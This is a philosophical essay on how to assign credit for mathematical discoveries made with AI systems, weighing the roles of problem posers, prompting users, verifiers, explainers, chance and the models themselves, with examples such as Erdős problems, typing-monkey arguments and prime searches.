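Erdős's part in the disproof of his conjecture fits this well. The result is valuable, and he posed the problem voluntarily. But he did not find the new construction, and finding it took no effort on his part. If the user is like the passenger in the helicopter, perhaps no human achieved the disproof.

Danaher and Nyholm present achievement gaps as the reverse of "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. In a reply, Tigard's *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens people's achievements but argues that this comparison rests on conceptual ambiguities. The two gaps do seem to differ in an important way. There is less reason to insist on finding a person to credit than a person to blame, because someone injured by a machine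 may have a claim to an explanation or compensation, while nobody is wronged when a theorem has no human discoverer.

Scripter replies that losing some achievements to automation need not leave people with fewer overall, because automation can also make new ones possible. Danaher, Nyholm and Scripter all write about paid work, but the point also applies to mathematics. Sawin could improve the new bound for unit distances only after it had been found, and the machine's proof motivated Conitzer to find his own.

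*Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that in some cases the AI system is itself the achiever. Its example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The paper holds that this victory has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's analysis. If this is right, there may always be an achiever to credit, but that doesn't support the poser's claim, because the credit would go to the system.

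Gowers is more comfortable with the idea that nobody gets the credit. He was discussing the Leiden Declaration, a statement with more than 3,000 signatories that asks mathematicians to keep credit and responsibility with humans. Gowers took part in the workshop that led to it but did not sign. He imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds, and puts its proofs into a form that a computer can check. A language model then explains the proofs as well as anyone could wish. Humans would have nothing left to take credit for. Gowers thinks this may be no worse than stars not being named after astronomers, and most stars having no name at all. He already holds that no human should get credit for the solution to the unit distance problem. Alon and colleagues, including Gowers, write that the result "is due to an internal model at OpenAI", and mention Erdős as the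 person who raised the problem.

The comparison with stars supports a point about names better than one about credit. An astronomer who discovers a star deserves credit even if the star gets only a catalogue number. Likewise, if mathematicians stopped naming theorems after people, some people would still have found proofs and others wouldn't have. Gowers's imagined future supports his conclusion for a different reason, namely that no human in it finds the proofs.

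A more practical objection is that mathematicians want credit and may lose motivation without it. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay institute, says mathematicians generally care less about money than about the beauty of the subject and fair recognition for their work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), a Chinese news report. Gowers shares part of the worry, fearing that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts and that mathematical culture could die out as a result. But he thinks preventing this will require mathematicians to care less about who owns a result. In any case, the need to keep people motivated is a reason to reward good questions and good explanations, but it doesn't show that the people who produce them deserve credit.

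The Clay institute's rules let it award no prize if it cannot decide whom to credit with a solution. It may face that choice with the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who says he discovered a proof "working with Claude", the company's AI model. Bridson says that the institute has not yet reached a conclusion about who should get the credit. The rules require at least two years of scrutiny after publication, so it has time to decide. They also let it divide a prize among several solvers or their heirs, and include whoever did earlier work on which a solution crucially depends, but they provide nothing for the heirs of the person who posed the problem.

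## The person who prompts the system, checks the answer and explains it

The user is closer to the result than the person who posed the problem. Erdős had been dead for thirty years when OpenAI's model refuted his conjecture, but someone had to put the question to the model. A user may choose a problem for the system, steer it towards a solution, check the output, and explain the result to others. Some users do all of this and others only choose the problem, so it helps to judge each contribution separately.

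### Choosing a problem for the system

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave number 1196 on Bloom's list to GPT-5.4 Pro, a model available to OpenAI's subscribers. The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {2, 3, 6} isn't, because 2 divides 6. Erdős gave each primitive set A a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in it. With András Sárközy and Szemerédi, he conjectured that if all the numbers in the set are at least x, then

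$$\sum_{n \in A} \frac{1}{n \log n} \le 1 + o(1),$$

where o(1) is an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved another of Erdős's conjectures about these scores in his doctoral thesis, but got stuck on this one.

Price knew none of this history when he entered the problem on an idle Monday afternoon. "I didn't know what the problem was," he says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. He thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised it was special and told experts. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says everyone who had worked on the problem began with much the same sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought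 to apply to this problem.

Choosing a problem can take a lot of skill. A mathematician who gave the model this problem because they suspected the usual first move was a mistake would deserve credit for some insight into why it was still open. Price chose much less deliberately. He and Barreto had started in late 2025 by giving ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's site, and he says he was just "doing Erdős problems" that afternoon, as he sometimes does. He deserves some credit for initiative, since anyone stuck on the problem could have bought the same subscription, but a simple script that sent the model every problem on the list would also have reached number 1196.

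A user may not even choose the problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, writing on the blog Computational Complexity, imagines somebody telling an AI agent only that it is a research mathematician and should read papers, prove theorems and write up the results. This user would learn which problem the agent had solved by reading its paper.

### One prompt or twenty

Price gave the model only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). In a comment that a reader copied to Hacker News, he says the model solved the problem in one go after about 80 minutes. By contrast, problem 851 took him more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's reasoning time.

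A user's credit should depend on what their messages contained rather than on how long the job took. One message that spots a gap and suggests how to close it supplies part of the proof, so it deserves more credit than twenty messages telling the model to carry on. O'Donnell's single suggestion to try proving NP-hardness first may have steered the model more than an afternoon of encouragement would have.

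People can often test whether a hint made the difference by running a model many times with it and many times without it, then comparing how often the model succeeds. They can't rerun a collaboration between two people this way. If GPT-5.5 disproved the unit distance conjecture just as often without Xiao Ma's small hint, he would deserve little credit for steering it, but he would deserve a good deal if it almost never succeeded without the hint.

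Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song say that they steered the system very little. Their November 2026 paper, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, is about finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. A method that used random choices already ran in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network. The best earlier method without random choices took time of order n α(n), where α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network people will ever build. Whether a linear-time method could work without randomness was a major open problem for decades.

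In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra on a mixture of its Ultra and Max effort settings. They verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Researchers seldom gain much by playing down their own part, so their account is fairly good evidence that the ideas weren't theirs.

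Other statements are harder to interpret. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), also from November, tackles an approximate version of the same problem for many computers working in parallel. It states that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra" and verified everything in the paper. This could mean that the authors had the ideas and the model criticised them, or the other way round. Requiring authors to disclose their use of AI doesn't settle who deserves credit for the ideas if the disclosures are this ambiguous.

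The user's claim to have steered the system is even weaker when an AI writes the prompt. One commenter on Fortnow's post proposed that the person who gave the prompt should be the unit distance proof's author. Another pointed out that an AI had generated the prompt, so perhaps the author was whoever wrote the prompt that produced it. But that person is a step further from the solution. If an AI-written prompt contains a decisive hint, the hint is part of the AI's work, and the user gets credit only for what they did to bring it about. OpenAI's prompt suggested no method, so no one deserves much credit for steering the system. Copyright law is similarly concerned with how far the user controlled the output.

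### The student who forwards emails

Fortnow also offers a thought experiment. Suppose you are writing a paper with a student by email, and you put in equal effort, so you will both be authors. Then you discover that the student has mostly been feeding your emails to ChatGPT and sending you its replies. Fortnow thinks the student should come off the author list, but that it would feel strange to publish the paper as yours alone.

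Both reactions seem right. An email program could have forwarded your messages to ChatGPT and returned the replies, and the paper would have been the same, so its success didn't depend on the student's competence. But you still did only your own half of the work, and removing the student's name doesn't mean that you had the ideas in the replies. The result seems strange only if the credit due to the people on the author list has to add up to all the work in the paper, which it won't if some of the ideas came from no human.

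The student deserves no credit for passing messages between you and ChatGPT, because that contributed no ideas. Deceiving you was wrong, but they would have deserved no more credit if they had told you their plan on the first day. It would be different if they had read the replies critically, thrown out the bad ones and asked ChatGPT to try again, which an email program couldn't have done. Fortnow says the student was "mostly" forwarding, so any credit they deserve must come from the rest of what they did.

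The discovery also means that you were using the model without knowing it. Your emails were the prompts, and the ideas in them steered the model. You deserve credit for that, even though you thought you were working with a student.

Price's part in finding the proof was more like the student's. He gave the model a problem and passed on its answer, although he was open about it. Fortnow holds that someone who answers an open question with a released model, even with a single prompt, should disclose the model's role but needn't add its developers as authors, because the model has become a tool. That may be a sensible rule for author lists, but it can leave the user as the only author simply because nobody else is eligible, so sole authorship doesn't show that the user found the answer.

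### Checking what comes out

A competent user, unlike a forwarding program, can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a system produces twenty proofs, nineteen of them wrong, and the user picks the correct one. The user didn't devise the proof, but their competence is the reason the published proof is correct. Someone less able would probably have published one of the others. If all twenty proofs had been correct, the user's checking would have made much less difference.

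Price could see that his proof looked right, but others had to establish that it was. Lichtman says that the model's raw output "was actually quite poor", and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Yet he also called the argument a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Khanna, Putterman and Song checked their proof themselves, so they have a claim to credit for verification that Price lacks.

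Physics World reports that too few people have the skills to check all the proofs AI systems now produce. This makes human checking valuable for now, but Lean is taking over much of it. Aaronson thinks a Lean proof makes a result considerably more certain than a mathematics journal would normally demand. People must still check the formal statement, but that is much less work than checking a long proof line by line.

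Mathematicians can know from a verified proof that a theorem is true without understanding why. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, some with Lean proofs. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is very hard to find solutions even slightly better than the ones standard methods give. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the results yet. The mathematician and writer David Bessis worries about this more generally, because people can't always follow a proof that Lean can verify.

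### Person A and Person B

Gowers imagines that person A gets a language model to solve an important open problem with one prompt, and a computer check removes any serious doubt about the proof. Person B makes the effort to digest the solution and explain it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks people will want B to get "the lion's share of the credit".

His fear for mathematical culture explains much of this. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician but nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect more slowly. Unlike Person A, Person B helps to keep human understanding of mathematics alive.

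That makes B's work worth rewarding, but the competence it took is a better basis for giving B credit. B had to understand an unfamiliar proof and find a clear way to present it, and someone less able would have failed, whereas a script might have been able to do everything Person A did.

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, also stress the work that comes after a solution. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding and insight. They say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify for years, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. Now, they write, companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or properly cited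 the earlier work. They say AI-conceived ideas "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject.

If they are right, B has done more than A for the main goal of mathematics. This shows how valuable B's work is, but it doesn't make B the person who solved the problem.

Finding a proof and understanding it used to go together more closely. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. Starting from 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, this gives 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, and finally 6 and 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but he noticed that doing this with nth powers always ends in n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) repeated.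 A person who struggles with a problem learns things like this even if they fail, while someone who gets the proof from a single prompt still has all of that to learn.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will not age well. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen says it may also take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces.

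Person B would then be a group whose members would have to share the credit. Something like this happened with problem 1196. Tao and Lichtman shortened the model's proof to bring out its main idea. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Tao then announced a longer paper by eight people, describing it as an effort to "digest and document" the developments around the problem. Price, who started as Person A, is one of the eight, so he is now also an author of the explanation.

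### Authors who must explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires researchers to explain the papers they submit. The committee for the 2027 conference says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Conferences are also meant to help researchers learn from each other, and a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions about the paper.

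Authors must therefore submit a 20- to 30-minute video with each paper, presenting the problem, the main results, the key ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a listed author has to give the talk and be visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but if they do and the talk is poor, they may reject the paper without considering its technical merits.

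The committee describes its new policies as experiments, and some deal with the number of papers rather than their authors' understanding. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public and named. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new policies, and the STOC list has 1,665.

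Under these rules, someone in Person A's position has to become at least partly a Person B or find a co-author who is one. This is a good way to make sure that speakers understand their papers, but it can't show who found the results, and the committee doesn't claim that it can. A researcher could get a proof from one prompt, study it for a month and give an excellent talk. The committee allows authors to use language models, expects them to disclose how they used them, and says that reviewers are still mainly judging the paper.

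### When AI explains the proof too

Gowers isn't confident that B's job will remain a human one. When anyone proposes a future role for humans, a pessimistic side of him asks why AI couldn't do it too. He imagines a future ChatGPT 8.2 that talks to you briefly about your background and tastes in mathematics and then writes the ideal textbook for you. He expects people to remain better at this work for "a little while yet". Even if they don't, he thinks something important would be lost if everyone learned mathematics privately from a machine, because mathematics would no longer be a collective endeavour.

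AI already does part of B's job. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. When she tried to read OpenAI's proof, she found it too badly written to follow without AI help. In a message Aaronson quotes, she says she asked Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. The proof still seemed alien to her, so Astra had not done the whole job. But anyone who passes on such an answer without working through it has only moved from Person A's position to that of the student with the emails.

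A person who explains a solution would deserve credit even if an AI could have explained it, but fewer people might need that person's explanation. Gowers compares B's credit to the gratitude readers feel towards someone who writes a beautiful textbook, and readers will feel less of that gratitude if they can all get a better book from a machine.

### Explaining a result and finding it

A more basic objection to giving B most of the credit is that explaining a result is a different success from finding it. If a lecturer finally makes Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem clear to students, they will be grateful, but they won't think the lecturer proved the theorem. B's explanation would be just as great a success if a human had found the proof. A's claim to the discovery is weak, but that doesn't transfer the credit to B, for the same reason that it doesn't transfer it to the person who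 posed the problem.

Gowers says B's credit would be of a slightly different kind from the admiration that mathematicians now get for talent, insight and hard work. So A and B need not be dividing one fixed amount of credit, even though the word "share" suggests that they are. B can deserve much more credit than A overall without deserving any for the discovery.

Explaining a proof sometimes leads to new discoveries. Sawin saw that the unit distance proof needed only one prime, which the model had missed, and he deserves credit for that. If Khanna, Putterman and Song's simplified version contains steps that weren't in the AI's argument, they deserve credit for those steps too.

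A user's claim to credit for the original discovery therefore depends mainly on how much they steered the system. The claim can also be stronger if choosing the problem took insight, or if the system gives many wrong answers and the user checked them. Price did very little of this on problem 1196, though he deserves some credit for trying the problem and for seeing that the answer was worth sending to Barreto. Khanna, Putterman and Song deserve credit for establishing that a long-sought algorithm works and for making it easier to understand, which is roughly what they say they contributed.

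## Random numbers and typing monkeys: credit for results found by chance

If credit depends on steering, a user who sends one bare prompt deserves little credit for a proof. Some people would give this user much more, because they see the AI system as a source of lucky output that the user put to good use. In the Computational Complexity discussion of the unit distance paper, the commenter who wanted to name the prompter as the author compared the proof to a paper based on random simulations, and gave the largest known prime number as an example. The person who ran the simulations is the author of such a paper.

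In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, the mathematician Michael Harris imagines that a gigantic pile of blocks falls over and accidentally spells out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He says the pile would not be the author. Harris wrote this in the summer of 2026, a few months before Alpöge found a real proof with Claude.

A source of random output seems to deserve no credit, but this doesn't mean the user deserves it instead. A passer-by who found Harris's blocks in an empty street would deserve credit for recognising a proof but not for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Scientists who use random numbers deserve more because they choose or design the method. For example, you can estimate π by scattering random points over a square and counting how many land inside the largest circle that fits in it, since the fraction approaches π/4. Any other decent random number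 generator would give you nearly the same answer. By contrast, a language model from 2022 could not have disproved Erdős's conjecture, even with the same prompt.

Harris instead concludes from the blocks that an author must intend to be one. But the blocks lack both skill and intentions, so the example can't show which matters. Suppose the pile fell into a correct proof half the times someone pushed it over, with a different theorem each time. The blocks would still have no intentions, but people would stop calling the proofs accidents and ask who had made the blocks, and how.

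Chance plays some part in a language model's answers. The software usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities the model has computed. The same prompt can therefore produce a valid proof in one run and a mistake in another.

### What typing monkeys can do

According to the infinite monkey theorem, a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random for ever will almost surely type any given text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. "Almost surely" means with probability 1. On a typewriter with 50 equally likely keys, the chance that six keystrokes spell "banana" is

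$$\left(\frac{1}{50}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{15{,}625{,}000{,}000}.$$

If the monkey types n separate blocks of six characters, the chance that none of them is "banana" is $(1 - 1/50^6)^n$. This is about 53% after 10 billion blocks and 0.17% after 100 billion, and it approaches zero as n grows. The same reasoning applies to any finite text.

For long texts, however, the wait is extremely long, because each extra character makes it 50 times longer. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta calculate the odds for chimpanzees pressing one key a second on a 30-key keyboard. A single chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in its working life. Even if a population of 200,000 chimpanzees kept typing until the heat death of the universe, in about $10^{100}$ years, the chance of producing Shakespeare's works would be less than 1 in $10^{7{,}448{,}000}$.

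The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the typing monkeys early in the twentieth century to illustrate extreme improbability. Barrow (2005), in *Outer space*, describes an online simulation whose best match with Shakespeare, after about $10^{39}$ simulated monkey-years, was 24 characters long. This is a reason to doubt that a correct three-page proof came about by chance.

### Finding the right page

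Even if the monkeys typed a proof, somebody would have to find it. In his 1939 essay "The Total Library", the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined everything that endless random typing would produce, including a proof of Fermat's theorem. This library would not have helped Wiles, because it would also contain every mistaken proof, and working out which volume to trust would be at least as hard as doing the mathematics.

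When the output is completely random, only the selector makes the result meaningful. An experiment described in Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare* helps show this. Ergon Cugler de Moraes Silva, a data analyst in São Paulo, had a program generate random characters until it produced the beginning of Hamlet's line "To be, or not to be, that is the Question". It needed about 60 characters on average to produce the "T" and about 345 million to produce "To be". By extrapolation, the whole line would take about $2.7 \times 10^{69}$ characters.

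Now suppose that someone who knows the line keeps each correct character as it appears and waits only for the next one. The line has 41 characters and each takes about 60 attempts, so the whole line would take roughly 2,500. The characters are still random, and the line appears quickly because the selector already knows it.

Nobody can select an unknown proof this way. Lean can verify a new formal proof, but a generator would still have to produce a valid one within a reasonable number of attempts.

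### Monkeys with a mathematical education

In 1979 the Yale physicist William Bennett improved the odds for a simulated monkey by making it type each letter as often as it occurs in ordinary languages and in Shakespeare. Its closest match to Hamlet's line began "TO DEA NOW NAT TO BE", which resembles English but is nonsense.

*The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore*, a blog post from Washington University in St. Louis, accepts that generating many arguments and discarding the failures is a little like using monkeys. But a true monkey is equally likely to type any string, whereas a language model trained on mathematics favours continuations that resemble real arguments. The model has learned common patterns of proof and analogies between different structures, so what mathematicians have written narrows its search from the start.

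The post's author also tried a public model on an open problem. With prompts in OpenAI's style, the model summarised the literature and pointed out that the problem was unsolved. When the author told it to act like a research mathematician, propose lemmas and find the bottleneck, it tried to solve the problem and reached the same reformulation in several runs. The author doesn't know whether that idea is any good, and the problem is still open, but a random typist would not keep returning to the same idea.

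Hugh Petrie made a similar point about how ideas evolve, long before language models. He argued that the monkey would be a fair comparison only if its typewriter had whole Elizabethan sentences and beliefs built in. A Shakespearean play would then no longer be obviously impossible, because the typewriter would already contain much human knowledge.

### Counting the bits

A simplified calculation shows how much work training can take away from the selector. Assume that a proof is 1,000 tokens long, that there are 50,000 possible tokens, and that exactly one text of this length is a valid proof. If every token is equally likely at every step, the chance of producing the proof is

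$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx \frac{1}{10^{4699}}.$$

Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, so choosing one out of N takes $\log_2 N$ bits. A selector would have to supply about 15,600 bits to find this proof.

Now suppose that a trained model produces the proof once in every 1,000 attempts. Over 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. To pick out a success, the grader has to supply only $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. The other 15,600 or so bits come from the model's training and the prompt.

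| How the text comes about | Chance of success per attempt | Bits left for the selector |
|---|---|---|
| Every token is equally likely | 1 in $10^{4699}$ | About 15,600 |
| Two tokens are equally likely at each step, and one is right | 1 in $10^{301}$ | 1,000 |
| A trained model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts | 1 in 1,000 | About 10 |
| A trained model succeeds every other time | 1 in 2 | 1 |

People can word a proof in many ways, but even if ten different tokens would work at every step, random typing would succeed only about once in $10^{3699}$ attempts.

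The grader's 10 bits still matter. If it wrongly passes 1% of the bad attempts, about 30 wrong proofs will get through with the three good ones, and people will have to separate them. The Washington University post argues that a grader makes it worthwhile to run a model many times, since nobody could read every attempt. Without a grader, more runs mostly produce more wrong proofs to read.

By the same calculation, a user can earn a share of the credit by giving the model a hint. A hint that raises the model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 supplies nearly 7 of the 10 bits and leaves the grader with about 3. OpenAI's prompt for the unit distance problem contained no such hint, so almost everything specific to the solution came from the model. If credit followed the source of the solution, the user would get very little.

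But the number of bits doesn't measure how much credit anyone deserves. Most of the 15,600 bits encode things that any competent writer of mathematics gets right, such as grammar and notation. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers describes a measure that ignores these things, an idea he has discussed with members of his research group. Roughly, the difficulty of a proof is the length of the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. Since experts could replace a hint of k bits by trying all $2^k$ possibilities, he suggests measuring difficulty by something like $2^k + t$, where t is the time they need to reconstruct the proof once they have the hint.

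For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first two hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third hint: try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The first hint might take only one bit, since it chooses between looking for a counterexample and looking for a proof. Gowers thinks it should count for more, because most experts believed the conjecture. He guesses that the whole series of hints would be fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances would need a considerably longer one. If so, the part of the disproof that experts had missed is a tiny fraction of the information in its text.

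A photocopier also shows why counting bits can't settle who deserves credit. It reproduces a page of mathematics almost perfectly, which random typing would never do, but nobody admires the photocopier for the mathematics. The model did something different, because it had no finished proof to copy. But even if its success came from its ability, it doesn't follow that it makes sense to think better of the model for it.

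### Can a model aim at the truth?

In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the blogger vzocca thinks luck explains the unit distance proof, even though the model did not type at random. A model may state that George Washington was born on Einstein's birthday because names and dates often occur together in its training data. On this view, the same process combined three techniques from number theory, and the combination happened to be valid. vzocca thinks the model deserves no credit for reaching the truth because it "cannot aim at truth", and that its reasoning looked purposeful only because such models are good at writing coherent text, whether or not it is true.

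But an archer's hits and misses also come from the same arm and the same bow. In Sosa's terms, we have to ask whether the hit came from the archer's skill. A model that could only write coherently would be extremely unlikely to produce a valid proof. If it had to guess between two plausible continuations at 100 crucial points, it would get them all right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

Developers also train models in ways that favour correct answers. Silicon Reckoner quotes a reply from Anthropic's Claude Fable that describes large-scale practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. It also quotes Tony Feng, a mathematician with extensive experience of such models, who thinks their mathematical ability comes mostly from statistical pattern matching at huge scale. The two explanations differ, but under either one a correct proof is not an accident.

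vzocca's better point is that outsiders don't know how many attempts lie behind the published success. vzocca calls the one-shot proof the hardest fact for the luck argument. But "one shot" may describe only the attempt that succeeded. The Washington University post thinks this is likely, because nobody would build a grader to judge a single answer. That inference is weaker than it looks. OpenAI was testing the model on a whole collection of problems, so one attempt at each would already have given it plenty to grade. The company also states that it had not set the model up to search through proof strategies.

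In later runs with the most computing, the model solved the problem about half the time. That success rate is more informative than the number of original attempts. A lottery winner doesn't have a 50% chance of winning again, so the original success was probably not that kind of fluke. OpenAI may have had many failures on other problems, but those would show that the model's ability is limited, not that it couldn't solve this one.

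A lower success rate can also be evidence of skill. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki analyses eleven independent attempts at a problem in arithmetic geometry. The model had to compute an exact large integer through seven steps, and only one attempt got it right. Eleven attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. But eleven guesses would be very unlikely to hit a particular large integer, and a selector would need only about 3.5 bits of information to pick out the correct attempt.

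vzocca also objects that the model could not tell its good proof from a bad one, and that people supplied all the judgement. This overlooks the AI grader that flagged the proof. The AI system as a whole therefore had some ability to recognise a good answer. How much is unclear, because OpenAI has not published how often the grader passes a wrong one.

### Whom the prime hunters credit

The Computational Complexity commenter's own example, the largest known prime, doesn't support giving all the credit to the user. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) looks for prime numbers of the form $2^p - 1$. Its volunteers run programs that apply a fixed test to one candidate after another, rather than generating numbers at random. Luck still plays a part because nobody knows beforehand which candidates are prime. Curtis Cooper, whose computers at the University of Central Missouri found a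 record prime in 2016, said, "I think it means I am very lucky". The online mathematics magazine Plus reports that he shares the credit with people who created the software and the server system.

In October 2024, GIMPS (2024) announced a new largest known prime, $2^{136{,}279{,}841} - 1$, which has 41,024,320 digits. Luke Durant, a former employee of the chipmaker Nvidia, found it after nearly a year of testing on thousands of graphics processors in 17 countries. The search cost him 2 million dollars, according to Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*. A test on a processor in Dublin showed that the number was probably prime, and a test on one in San Antonio confirmed it the next day.

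GIMPS officially credits "L. Durant, M. Preda, G. Woltman, A. Blosser, et al." Mihai Preda and George Woltman developed the software, and Aaron Blosser maintains the server. The "et al." stands for the thousands of volunteers who tested numbers that turned out not to be prime. The list doesn't include any processors or programs.

Including those volunteers makes sense if the discovery is a success of the whole search. A volunteer who runs the same program on a number that isn't prime shows as much skill as one who finds a prime. Durant still has a stronger claim than most, because he built the infrastructure to run the software on so many machines. This took competence as well as money, and it made finding a prime much more likely. Price did nothing comparable when he pasted an Erdős problem into a chat window.

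The developers of the GIMPS software also have a claim to credit, because they programmed the test that Durant's processors ran. GIMPS is therefore an imperfect precedent for AI developers, who didn't program the steps of the unit distance proof into their model.

### A monkey's *Don Quixote*

Even random typing could, in principle, produce something valuable. In a story by Borges, a modern author named Pierre Menard writes passages identical to parts of *Don Quixote* without copying them, and the narrator treats them as a new and richer work. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin think Menard merely made another copy of Cervantes's text, as a printing press could. They argue that if one of infinitely many monkeys typed the text, the result would be as much an instance of *Don Quixote* as Cervantes's manuscript. Goodman adds elsewhere that it would be open to all the same interpretations.

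The literary theorist Gérard Genette replies that Goodman begs the question, presumably because Goodman assumes that a work is nothing more than its text. What the writer meant may well matter for a novel. Woodcock and Falletta leave open whether an intended text and an identical accidental one are the same output, but they note that generative AI has made the question pressing.

Goodman and Elgin's view is easier to accept for proofs. In a valid proof, each step follows from the previous ones regardless of what anyone meant by it, so a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be a proof if a monkey typed it. But this doesn't mean the monkey deserves credit. Goodman and Elgin are arguing about which work the monkey has typed, and in their view a monkey's *Don Quixote* would still be Cervantes's novel.

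The philosopher Jorge Gracia asks who the author would be if a monkey typed *Hamlet*. One answer is Shakespeare, with the monkey as his agent, and another is whoever finds the pages and recognises the play. Gracia sees difficulties with both. For example, the monkey might type the play before Shakespeare is born.

The same difficulty arises if the monkey types a new proof, because no earlier author has written it. Whoever found it among the monkey's pages would deserve credit for recognising it, perhaps a great deal if that took real mathematical skill. But nobody would have devised the argument, so the proof would be nobody's achievement.

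## The AI system itself

OpenAI's model has mathematical skill, unlike a monkey typing at random, and it refuted Erdős's conjecture without a hint from its user. The system itself is therefore a candidate for credit.

Many mathematicians reject the idea of crediting an AI system as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, asks them to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed it, but his comment in the declaration's *Signatories* says it is "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors.

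### An honest account of where a proof came from

Around the beginning of August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model found the solutions. One result settles, in every dimension, how large a convex body can be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would be dishonest and would misrepresent both what the system did and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, and take responsibility for correctness.

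The argument has three steps:

1. Naming someone as the author of a proof tells readers that this person worked out at least part of the argument.
2. No person worked out any of these arguments.
3. Therefore, naming a person as the author would mislead readers.

The first premise holds fairly well in mathematics, though less well in fields where senior authors may only guide a project. The second depends largely on OpenAI's own account. The company has published a narration of the model's thinking for each solution, but it sells its models, so it benefits if people believe the models work alone.

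Harris is suspicious of the company's motives. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, he quotes one of the declaration's authors, who finds it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and no credit. He also ran the statement through Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI-written text. It classified the sentence about honest attribution as AI-written and the rest as human. Harris has no opinion on how reliable Pangram is, but if it was right, OpenAI used AI to write that sentence without saying so. Still, none of this makes the argument wrong. If a system really did find a proof, a person who signs as its discoverer is misleading people.

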